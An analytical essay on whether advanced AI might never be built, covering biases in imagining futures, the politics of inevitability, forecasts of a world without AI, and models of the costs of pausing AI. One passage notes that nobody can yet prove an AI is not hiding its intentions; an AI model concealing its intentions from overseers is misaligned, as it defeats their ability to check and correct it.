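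People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people do this by running a kind of mental simulation, treating an outcome as likely if they can easily think of a story that leads to it.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In the first of two experiments, held before the 1976 American presidential election with 97 undergraduates, students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate. Carroll notes that in earlier studies, explaining a hypothetical event had also made it seem more likely.

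This effect probably lowers people's estimates of the chance that advanced AI is never developed, because the best-known AI scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe its arrival. Arrival is also easier to picture, since it is an event with a date and a place, while "never" is a long series of years in which that event doesn't happen.

Trying to imagine a world in which advanced AI is never developed might make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) found that the effect of imagining an illness depended on how easy it was to picture. Imagining an illness that was hard to picture could make people think they were less likely to catch it. If the same is true of technology, someone who tries and fails to picture a thousand-year ban on advanced AI may consider it less likely than if they had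 never tried.

Vivid detail can have the opposite effect and make a scenario seem too likely. People commit what Tversky and Kahneman called the "conjunction fallacy" when they judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim that the story includes. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, credit Paul Schoemaker with bringing this research into scenario planning in 1993, through work with MBA students on the fallacy and on overconfidence. They consider this a rare case of experimental work in a field that has developed mostly through practice. A well-written account of inspectors, chip factories and a grateful public could make a permanent ban seem more likely than it is, and a well-written account of an AI company in 2027 could do the same for advanced AI.

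### What happens when experts list the routes

Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise in which some of them considered whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. When Tetlock asked the simple question, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. He then divided the answers into more specific scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. Their probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average.

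The effect was largest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes were normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. But after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to one, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The exercise also did not make the hedgehogs more open-minded.

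This could affect a forecast about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance and "eventually" 90%. They then divide "never" into the five routes described earlier and give each 4%, because each seems at least conceivable. "Never" now has 20%, and the total is 110%. Scaling the total back to 100% leaves "never" at about 18%, nearly twice the original figure, although the forecaster has learned nothing. Dividing "eventually" into several kinds of breakthrough and leaving "never" whole would bias the forecast the other way.

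Listing the routes to an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In seven main and six supplementary experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people gave lower estimates of an outcome's overall probability after seeing the smaller probabilities of the separate routes to it. If five mutually exclusive routes to "never" each have a 2% chance, they add up to 10%, but a reader who sees the separate figures might dismiss "never" as a 2% possibility.

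The two findings are compatible. Tetlock's experts supplied the probabilities themselves and set each one too high, whereas Karmarkar and Kupor gave people low figures, which pulled down their estimates of the total. A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the total first, then the parts, and looking for the reason if the two don't match.

Tetlock also found that his experts nearly always estimated odds as if their own understanding of the world was correct. Someone who believes that advanced AI requires only more computing power may be right to give "never" a tiny probability if that belief is true. But they should also estimate how likely "never" would be if the belief is false, and average the two probabilities.

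Some of the hedgehogs defended their failed forecasts by saying that the long-term trends were still clear, even if particular events were hard to predict. But their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could have been right about the trends. People who say advanced AI is bound to come eventually are making a similar claim, and they need more than confidence to support it.

These studies suggest how people might misjudge non-development, but none of them asked people whether a technology would ever exist, so they can't show how large the errors are. Overall, the errors probably lower most people's estimates of the chance that advanced AI is never developed, because most people come across many stories about AI arriving and very few about its permanent absence. The errors may raise the estimates of people who study non-development closely.

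### Inevitability as a public story

The shortage of stories about AI's absence may result from "the manufacture of inevitability", as O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). AI executives repeat that AGI is coming whether or not anyone likes it, and journalists treat each new model as a step toward AGI. Investors then fund AI companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be there, and governments avoid regulating their national champions. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff. Once people accept that AGI is inevitable, O'Sullivan writes, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

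He finds the same assumption in the vocabulary. Treating "alignment" as the central problem, for example, means assuming that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. Scholars of science and society use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of the future that institutions support and that shapes what people try to build.

Borretti makes a related complaint that people who take superintelligence for granted don't seriously consider preventing it. An AI executive concludes that their own company should build it first, a national-security official concludes that America must beat China to it, and a safety researcher concludes that someone must make it safe in time.

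The rules of one competition show how this narrowing can happen without anyone intending it. Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* invited entrants to describe plausible and hopeful worlds in 2045, on the condition that AGI had existed for at least five years. The institute wanted to encourage positive visions of a future with AGI, which is a reasonable aim, and it now campaigns against building superhuman AI. But the contest still added detailed worlds with AGI and none without it. Iowa State University's *Worldbuilding Competition Rules Instructions* (2024) set a looser condition, asking judges to consider whether each world was "shaped by Artificial Intelligence", which a world with only today's AI could easily be.

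Stories also improve as they are retold. Eidinow and Ramirez argue in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible* that people judge plausibility partly by what "feels right" within their culture, and that a plausible story develops through conversation. One person tells it, another objects, and the first revises it until both are satisfied. Stories about thinking machines taking over have gone through decades of such revision. Stories in which people permanently refuse to build them have had far less, so they would probably seem cruder even if the events they describe were equally likely. For a similar reason, *AI in 2035*, an essay that doubts AGI is imminent, urges people to turn alternatives into vivid stories as well as argue for them.

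People may tell the story of inevitability because it describes real incentives, not mainly because it serves the powerful. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would drive AI forward, long before any company could profit from saying so. AI is also useful enough to sell without claims that it is inevitable. H.F. wanted AI stopped and still came to think that a permanent halt was unrealistic, which is hard to explain if the story mainly serves the powerful. O'Sullivan points out that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century, and that the date keeps slipping. That was a strong objection to inevitability for a long time, but the recent progress of AI models has weakened it.

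Both explanations are probably partly right. A hospital that buys an AI tool because it works doesn't need to believe in AGI, and would still want the tool if the public story changed. But much of the investment in frontier models depends on investors expecting something far more valuable than today's products, and governments race partly because they believe their rivals will. If those beliefs changed, some of the incentives would change too. O'Sullivan doesn't measure how much of the race depends on belief, which would be very hard to do.

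O'Sullivan's alternatives include Indigenous communities governing their own data, workers controlling information about themselves, and small models that run on little power. He says these are about who controls technology, not whether AGI arrives. They wouldn't prevent advanced AI, because a company elsewhere could still build it.

### From "hard to imagine" to "unlikely"

The argument from imagination has two premises and a conclusion.

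1. Nobody can imagine in detail a world that never develops advanced AI.
2. If nobody can imagine a future in detail, it is unlikely.
3. Therefore, a world that never develops advanced AI is unlikely.

People have imagined parts of these worlds. MIRI's staff have worked out which chips inspectors would count, and Vinge sketched 50,000 years without a singularity in a 2007 talk. But nobody has convincingly described a world in which people keep the ability to build advanced AI and still never do so. Part of the difficulty isn't specific to AI, since nobody can describe any society 10,000 years from now in reliable detail.

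People also know few examples that would help them imagine such a world. If Maas is right that technologies nobody built tend to drop out of the historical record, most people have heard far more stories of invention than of lasting restraint.

The second premise fails because it would also count against advanced AI. Futures with AGI are hard to picture too, as Vinge's "opaque wall" suggests. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* notes that people usually imagine AGI appearing in a world much like the present, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. Even people who have worked out such a future in detail may not believe it. On *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about its worldbuilding contest, one entrant called it "extremely contrived" that AGI could develop as fast as in their own story and be handled well enough for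 humanity to have a real chance of survival.

Either someone eventually builds advanced AI or nobody ever does, so the probabilities of these two futures add up to 100%. Both futures are hard to imagine, but they can't both be less than 50% likely, so being hard to imagine doesn't make a future unlikely.

A defender of the argument could answer that the two futures are hard to imagine in different ways. People can easily see how advanced AI might be developed but can't picture life afterward. They can picture life without it fairly well but can't see what would permanently prevent its development. The difficulty of finding a cause matters more for probability, because a future needs a cause but can happen without anyone understanding it in advance.

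This is a better argument, but its strength depends on how hard people have looked for a cause. Suppose that someone initially gives a 20% chance that a lasting obstacle to advanced AI exists. If a thorough search would find such an obstacle 60% of the time, then a search that finds nothing should reduce their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

If the search was so casual that it would have found a real obstacle only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

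The search for a permanent obstacle to advanced AI has so far been fairly casual. The most detailed plans for stopping AI aim to delay it, and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios end within a decade. The failure to find such an obstacle is therefore only modest evidence that none exists. It is even weaker evidence that the world could not go without advanced AI for fifty or a hundred years, because people have already described several obstacles that might last that long.

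## Whether a world without advanced AI would go well

How long a world without advanced AI would last is a separate question from how good life in it would be, since it could be miserable for millennia or pleasant but end within eighty years. Debates often merge the two questions because people who think humanity needs AI tend to predict both collapse and stagnation without it. These predictions are hard to combine, since a civilization that collapses this century can't also stagnate for 100,000 years.

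### A grim forecast

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, in which the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed a debate about pausing AI. He put the chance that, without AI, people end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at more than 50%, and the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

Alexander thought that humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expected the world to grow poorer and its institutions to decay through some mixture of economic and technological stagnation, totalitarianism, mob rule, falling fertility and "dysgenics", a supposed genetic decline in traits such as intelligence. He normally worried little about these problems because he expected new technology to change everything in the few generations they would take to become critical, but banning AI would prevent that.

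His two percentages measure different things. Venezuela is poor and badly governed, but its people are alive and it could recover. Alexander did not say how much of the 50% was the chance of death. If a fifth of it was, the chance of death without AI would be about 10%, half of his figure for AI. He thought that short, well-designed pauses could help, and did not conclude that companies should hurry.

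David Mathers, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the links Alexander had offered as evidence of decline and found that none supported it. One concerned progress slowing rather than reversing. Another concerned "cost disease", in which services such as teaching get more expensive as other industries become more productive. Mathers noted that cost disease has coexisted with 200 years of growth, and another commenter added that growth causes it. Alexander himself had argued, in the linked article on fertility and dysgenics, that both were less threatening than some people believe.

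This reply is convincing about decline, but none of the links Mathers examined concerned synthetic biology, so his criticism does not address Alexander's main fear. Another forum reader found the 50% figure alarming and asked for research to test it, because it would matter a great deal whether it was true. The evidence so far covers some of Alexander's causes separately.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

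Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a large pandemic by starting from history. In the past 100 years, four pandemics passed a threshold of 0.0118% of the world's population dying in a year, which would be about a million people in 2029. At four per century, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ ≈ 33.5%.

The forecasters then considered adjustments. Medicine has improved and people learned from covid. But people also travel more and may refuse another round of restrictions, and more bacteria resist antibiotics.

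At that rate, a century without such a pandemic would be very unlikely. But covid killed many times more than a million people, and civilization continued. The calculation is of little use for estimating the risk from a pathogen that somebody designs to be worse than anything in nature, because that has never happened. Any such estimate depends on judgments about how easy the weapon would be to make and who would want to use it.

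Broader forecasts are also well below Alexander's. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 20% among experts and 9% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. These totals include AI, so the participants' figures for everything else would be lower. However, the totals do not cover a slow decline, and nobody has a record of success at forecasting 80 years ahead.

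An essay from Open Philanthropy argues that every known risk, with the possible exception of advanced AI, is much more likely to cause a lesser catastrophe than extinction. It argues that civilization would probably recover, though this is uncertain because nobody fully understands what caused progress in the first place. Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, but not whether the survivors would stagnate forever, which is a large part of what pessimists fear. Vinge's cycle of disasters and recoveries falls between recovery and permanent stagnation.

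People can also reduce these risks without advanced AI. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, even for governments that give no special weight to the distant future. An estimate of these risks over the next century therefore has to include a guess about how much governments will do to reduce them.

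People could still misuse AI if it were frozen at its December 2026 level. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that someone can do great harm by breaking one link in a chain, even if AI cannot yet strengthen every link. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same models could help defenders find the flaws first, and a freeze would give defenders time to catch up because the attackers' AI would no longer improve. Frozen AI would probably make the first decade more dangerous than a world with only the AI of 2020, but its effect over a century is much harder to guess. Frozen AI would change the risk of nuclear war less, because the weapons and rivalries existed before the models.

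### When ideas run out with people

Falling fertility is the easiest of Alexander's causes to measure, and the trend has strengthened since he wrote. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its main projection has the population peaking in 2084 at just under 10.3 billion (Our World in Data, 2024). In a paper published in August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project a much earlier peak, in 2056, at 9 billion. They estimate that in 2026 births worldwide probably fell below the level needed to replace the population, according to Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026).

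Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what a permanent decline could do to living standards. In many economic models, growth comes from new ideas, and ideas come from people. An idea is also "nonrival", meaning that everyone can use it at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. In Jones's simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population, which shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If income per person now grows at rate g and the population shrinks at rate η, income eventually levels off at

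today's income × e^(g/η).

With both rates at 1%, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as today. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

In a second version, ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which fits the evidence better. Income then levels off at

today's income × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ).

Here γ measures how strongly a larger population raises income in the long run, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The table applies Jones's formulas with both rates at 1%. The last column adds an invented assumption that frozen AI permanently doubles the ideas each person produces.

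| Version | Income after 100 years | Final income | Final income if AI doubles output of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas stay equally easy to find | 88% above today's | 172% above | 639% above |
| Ideas get harder to find (γ = 1/3, λ = 1) | 43% above | 59% above | 91% above |
| Ideas get harder to find (γ = 3/8, λ = 3/4) | 55% above | 91% above | 152% above |

After a century, the population is only 37% of what it was at the start, but people are richer than they are now, so none of these futures resembles Venezuela. Frozen AI would make people richer still, but it would not restore permanent growth, because the number of people using it would still fall each year.

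Population decline is a more serious problem than limited income growth. If the population fell from 8.3 billion by 1% a year, only a million people would be left after about 900 years. In a discussion of Jones's paper, Kortum (2022) felt wistful imagining those last million people, but was not sure he cared that they would be only 2.7 times richer than us.

Jones presents the result as a neglected possibility, not a forecast, and it depends on strong assumptions. One is that fertility stays below replacement forever. Another is that everyone is equally likely to have new ideas, so a shrinking society cannot compensate by training a larger share of its people as scientists. The model also assumes that knowledge never disappears. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall, which would make the pessimists' case much stronger.

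The fertility assumption is the weakest over several centuries. Jones notes that groups with many children could come to dominate, and mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman. A community of ten million growing by 2% a year would reach eight billion in about 330 years if its children kept having large families.

Governments might also raise the birth rate, but Jones finds that they could act too late. If knowledge per person has grown very large, an extra person adds so little to it that even the best policy leads to an empty planet. In Jones's main calibration, it becomes too late only after productivity growth has fallen below 0.1% a year, so governments would have a long warning.

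A smaller population may also have advantages, because fewer people would share fixed resources such as land. Eden and Kuruc (2023) weigh this Malthusian effect against the loss of ideas and describe the overall effect on living standards as very uncertain.

Population decline could help explain why advanced AI never arrives. Suppose the annual hazard starts at 1% and is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by 1% a year, the hazards for all future years add up to about 1, which leaves a 37% chance that nobody ever builds it. The hazard might not fall this way, because a few people with good computers could achieve more than millions did before. Most people also would not choose a scenario that lasts because humanity is dying out.

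### Growth with the AI that already exists

The closest historical comparison to a world that keeps today's AI but never improves on it comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, about 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

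The reason is that production depends on many tasks that complement each other. A restaurant with an infinitely fast dishwasher still has to wait for the cook. Most growth therefore came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary, and they identified when tasks became automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they describe as "heroic" measurement.

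A freeze on AI capability would be milder than this. Companies have not yet applied the models of December 2026 to every task the models can do, so automation could continue for years or decades. Engineers could also build better machines that are not advanced AI. But Balsinde (2026), summarizing a talk by Jones and Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that infinite productivity in existing software tasks alone would raise GDP by only about 2%, because other tasks would hold production back.

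The same bottlenecks affect how much people would give up by never building advanced AI. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In that case, a world without advanced AI might lose little for two generations. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model explode around 2060, and the loss would be enormous. Recent AI progress makes the faster path more believable, but it doesn't show that the remaining bottlenecks will disappear.

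### Whether stagnation would be a catastrophe

Some longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future, think surviving without advanced AI would be almost as bad as extinction. They argue that people need advanced AI to settle other stars, master biology and protect themselves from every natural disaster. Without it, technology would stagnate permanently, and humanity might live on Earth about as well as today for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or supervolcano wiped it out. In one illustration, that future has only a billionth of the value that was possible. On this view, stagnation would be an "existential catastrophe" under definitions that include the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

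The figure of one billionth is an assumption, and it is small only because the alternative is assumed to be vast. If eight billion people were alive at any time, 100,000 years would contain about 11 trillion lives of 75 years each, roughly 90 times the number of people born so far. Someone who cares mainly about whether those lives go well may reasonably consider that future a great success.

It is also unclear why technology would stagnate for so long. Scientists in this world would have 100,000 years to work on asteroids and disease, with the AI of 2026 to help them. Anyone confident that they would fail must think that advanced AI is the only way to achieve these goals. The argument that advanced AI is necessary is stronger for settling other stars than for deflecting asteroids, which seems much easier than running a civilization across interstellar distances.

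The comparison also depends on how long the future with AI would last. Many longtermists believe in a "time of perils", a fairly short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. A forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad describes a version with fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, after which the risk stays below 1% a century. Thorstad examined three arguments for this view, including the hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and found none convincing. If the danger never passes, a future with advanced AI may also be short, so people who never build it would give up less. But they would face the same continuing risks, so Thorstad's doubts are also a reason to doubt that a world without AI would last.

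A simpler case for AI avoids speculation about space settlement and concerns people who are already alive. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster development largely because it would bring better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to billions of living people. By this argument, even a peaceful, prosperous world without advanced AI could involve a real loss, if some of its people die of diseases that AI would have cured.

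### The hopeful case

The most detailed optimistic account is the LessWrong post *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, which lists many hopeful projects. Some are close to existing technology, such as abundant solar and nuclear power, for which the author thinks the remaining barriers are increasingly regulatory. The author also hopes for more automation of dull and badly paid work, genetic engineering against malaria, commercial spaceflight, taxes on land value and easier entry to licensed professions. More speculatively, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, might replace much of the drug approval process, and cryonics might preserve people until medicine can revive them.

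The author explicitly declines to argue that such a world is likely. He or she wanted to show that there would be things worth working toward, and asks readers to set aside their own probabilities while they picture them. The post therefore can't refute Alexander's estimate. At most it shows that a good century without AGI doesn't depend on any one unlikely breakthrough, since progress on several of these projects could help with the others.

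One commenter objected that the post was "generalizing from fictional evidence" because its list includes dath ilan, a world invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The average person there shares Yudkowsky's main personality traits, so the population is much smarter, kinder and better coordinated than ours. The commenter pointed instead to the recent pandemic, which they thought showed how badly institutions work. The author replied that extrapolating from an imaginary premise can be useful, and denied drawing any conclusion from dath ilan about what will happen. The objection is right about dath ilan, but the rest of the list doesn't depend on it and includes technologies that already work, such as solar panels and nuclear plants.

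Life extension drew a stronger objection. Researchers have to wait decades to find out whether a treatment slows aging, so progress without AI could take many generations. One commenter guessed ten, during which about 80 billion people would die. That death toll depends on the commenter's guess and on the assumption that advanced AI would solve the problem quickly. AI companies spend far more than anyone spends on studying aging, so a society that gave up advanced AI could move some of that money and talent into medicine. AI tools like those of 2026 would also help, especially with designing drugs, but they couldn't shorten a forty-year trial.

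The same commenter expected the next 60 to 100 years without AI to resemble the last 60, with more regulation and an older population. The commenter meant this as a warning, but the last 60 years were a good period for most people by historical standards. World life expectancy rose by more than fifteen years.

The author also thinks that a good future will eventually need AGI. The author noticed that critics who dismissed every project on the list treated those projects much as the author treats plans for making AGI safe, and asked whether a "doomer" is just someone who extends the same pessimism "one technology further".

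### Accepting the human condition

Another reply to the pessimists is that people might not need much more progress. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who imagined 10,000 more years of human dominance thought this was true of the world around 2010. The writer later changed their mind about whether people could halt technology, but not about whether halting it would be good.

Several people who replied thought it would be a poor choice. Some said that death is bad and that a world with longer lives would be much better. Another said that a return to 2010 would do nothing for the animals suffering on factory farms. Others doubted that the world of 2010 was stable, noting that the Roman and Chinese empires eventually fell. One thought nuclear war was inevitable over decades or centuries unless people found a better political order.

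The writer answered that a collapse is not extinction, since people have recovered from collapses before, and so would have preferred even a certain collapse to a 5% chance that AGI kills everyone. This preference is coherent, but holding it means accepting that a world without AGI might lose what made it attractive.

The proposal also excludes more than advanced AI. It rules out life extension and any AI with much social or economic effect, so a world that kept the AI of December 2026 would violate it. People could refuse advanced AI and still cure diseases, live longer and automate boring jobs, so someone who finds the world of 2010 depressing has little reason to reject such a future.

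### Why the cause matters

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "a world without AI" as a single future. A commenter on the positive visions post suggested that doubts about whether governments can stop superintelligence are probably related to doubts about whether they can solve anything else. If governments stopped it, they would have shown that they can make and enforce a very difficult agreement, so they would be more likely to control dangerous pathogens and avoid nuclear war. Alexander's 50% would therefore probably be too high for that world.

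The reverse is true if a war destroys the chip factories, because one of the feared disasters has then already happened, and the survivors are poorer and more likely to fight again. If AI merely turns out to be too difficult, its absence is little evidence of how well governments cooperate, and the ordinary risks of the century remain roughly as they were. A treaty held together by surveillance and fear is harder to judge because it might prevent other disasters while producing totalitarianism, which Alexander listed among them.

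## What follows for arguments about pausing AI

Hardly anyone who campaigns for a pause wants advanced AI never to exist, but arguments about a pause still involve beliefs, often unstated, about whether that could happen. Some critics dismiss a pause because they think somebody will build advanced AI anyway, while others fear that a pause would stop it for good. Critics also complain that nobody can describe how a pause would end.

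### Whether a pause is futile

The futility argument goes like this.

1. No credible future lacks advanced AI, so somebody will eventually build it.
2. A pause can therefore only delay advanced AI.
3. Delay achieves nothing.
4. Therefore, a pause is futile.

A supporter of a pause can accept that somebody will eventually build advanced AI and still think delay is useful. Even a five-year delay could be worthwhile if researchers make AI safer in the meantime or governments get better at handling it.

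A better version of the argument is that the delay would leave the world no better prepared, or worse prepared. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that a pause would probably backfire politically even if its advocates are right about the risks. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data center construction. According to a reply, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he thinks AI is going fairly well at present because several developers are competing, democracies control the chip supply chain, and there is little "compute overhang" (computing power that developers could suddenly exploit once a pause ended). He also expects politicians to produce a "second best" pause, which one country would adopt alone and without measures such as export controls.

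According to the reply, Leicht wrongly treats a pause as a random redraw from a fixed set of possible AI timelines, which would probably make things worse if the present is better than average. But a pause wouldn't change everything at random. Democracies would still control most of the chip supply chain after two years, though perhaps not after twenty, so Leicht's argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones. In what appears to be his own comment on the exchange, Leicht adds that developers now know advanced AI is feasible and would look for other ways to build it. Their efforts would make a pause less effective, but not useless.

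Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects a pause to bring another "winter" in alignment research, in which progress stalls and false speculations become orthodoxy because nobody can test them. This objection was more serious in 2023 than it is now, because researchers could spend a pause studying models that already do expert mathematics and work on their own for days. But if the worst problems appear only in stronger systems, researchers might learn little about those problems until somebody built one.

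### Whether a pause could become permanent

Other critics fear that a pause would work too well.

1. A temporary pause could become permanent.
2. A permanent absence of advanced AI would be a disaster.
3. Therefore, a pause risks disaster.

This argument is awkward to combine with the futility argument, because it requires that a pause might last, and if the futility argument is right, a pause can't. Belrose opposes a pause on both grounds but presents them as alternatives. In Belrose's view, a global pause is unlikely, but if one happened, the government that enforced it might become a permanent tyranny. The two objections are consistent as long as a critic divides the probability between the two outcomes and doesn't treat each as certain.

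Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, makes the most detailed case that a pause could last a long time. He gives a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. His threshold for advanced AI is slightly higher than matching people at research, because he also requires the AI to cost less than $25 an hour.

Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary halt, as Germany did with nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which he thinks roughly describes American nuclear power since 1990. But he also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 one on recombinant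 DNA research.

He expects governments to extend an AI pause by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a requirement to prove safety might go unmet for decades or even centuries. Compute overhang would also grow, making it more and more frightening to let developers start again.

A pause would get harder to maintain over time, though. Barnett estimates that human-level AI could eventually be trained with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even an international ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that a culture of distrust might outlast it.

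In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and states would almost certainly rather end a pause than live under totalitarianism. He thought most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from outcomes other than an indefinite pause. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This shows tyranny is common within countries, but it is weaker evidence that the whole world would accept one government to stop AI.

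David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, said he wanted permanent restrictions on dangerous systems but would allow any that experts could show to be safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that improves power plants. Under such rules, governments could keep the restrictions forever and still allow advanced AI.

Barnett himself didn't consider a truly permanent halt particularly plausible. Even a small chance could matter, however, if the result were bad enough. Suppose that a short pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but has a probability q of never ending. Let a future with successful advanced AI be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a permanent world without advanced AI w. The pause is worthwhile if

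0.9(1 − q) + wq > 0.8.

If permanence is as bad as extinction, so that w is 0, the pause is worthwhile as long as q is below about 11%. If w is 0.5, the limit rises to 25%. If w is above 0.8, the pause is worthwhile however likely it is to become permanent. Longtermists who think stagnation would waste almost all of humanity's potential therefore have good reason to worry about even a modest chance of a permanent pause, and much more reason than people who think a world without advanced AI could be nearly as good as one with it.

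### How long a pause can pay for itself

Even a pause that ends on time leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. The following example is only an illustration. Suppose again that a pause halves the AI risk from 20% to 10%, and that successful advanced AI would remove every other risk to humanity's survival. Without a pause, humanity survives with probability 0.8. With a pause of T years, it survives with probability 0.9 × e^(−aT), where a is the annual log risk from everything else. The two are equal when

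T = ln(0.9/0.8) / a.

If the other risks add up to a chance c per century, then a = −ln(1 − c)/100. The last column of the table shows how long a world that refused advanced AI altogether could last before its other risks added up to the original 20% risk from AI.

| Other risks per century | Longest pause that pays | Time until other risks reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 112 years | 212 years |
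| 5% | 230 years | 435 years |
| 1% | 1,172 years | 2,220 years |

Alexander's estimate of more than 50% would allow a pause of at most 17 years if all of it were the chance of extinction, or about 112 years if only a fifth of it were.

The calculation assumes that a pause brings the same safety benefit whether it lasts one year or a hundred, and that it doesn't change the other risks. But countries that can agree on a pause might also be better at avoiding war, and enforcing the pause could start one. The calculation also ignores poverty, tyranny and the ordinary deaths of people who might have lived longer with advanced AI. If advanced AI would only halve the other risks, every figure in the middle column doubles.

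Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, assumes that safety improves gradually. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If AI risk falls at a rate r and the risk from other causes is h, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches h/(h + r). With r at 10% a year and h at 0.1% a year, that is about 1%. If AI risk started at 20%, it would take roughly 30 years to fall to that level.

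Binder warns that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch after only eight years, at a risk of about 9%.

In Binder's model, refusing AI forever is never the best choice if the other risks to human survival stay above some fixed minimum. Humanity would then eventually die out without AI, so any chance of success would be better than none. A survival argument for "never" therefore needs those other risks to keep shrinking, just as a credible scenario for "never" needs the annual chance of developing advanced AI to keep shrinking. But Binder treats all successful outcomes as equally good and leaves out fates worse than extinction, and changing either assumption could change the answer.

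### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths of individuals instead of the extinction of the species. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

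His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

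If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A second model lets people wait while researchers reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The death rate before launch is m₀ = 1/40 a year and the rate afterward is m₁ = 1/1,400. If the initial risk is p and safety improves at a continuous rate r, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

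or zero if that is negative. Some of the results are below.

| Risk reduction per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
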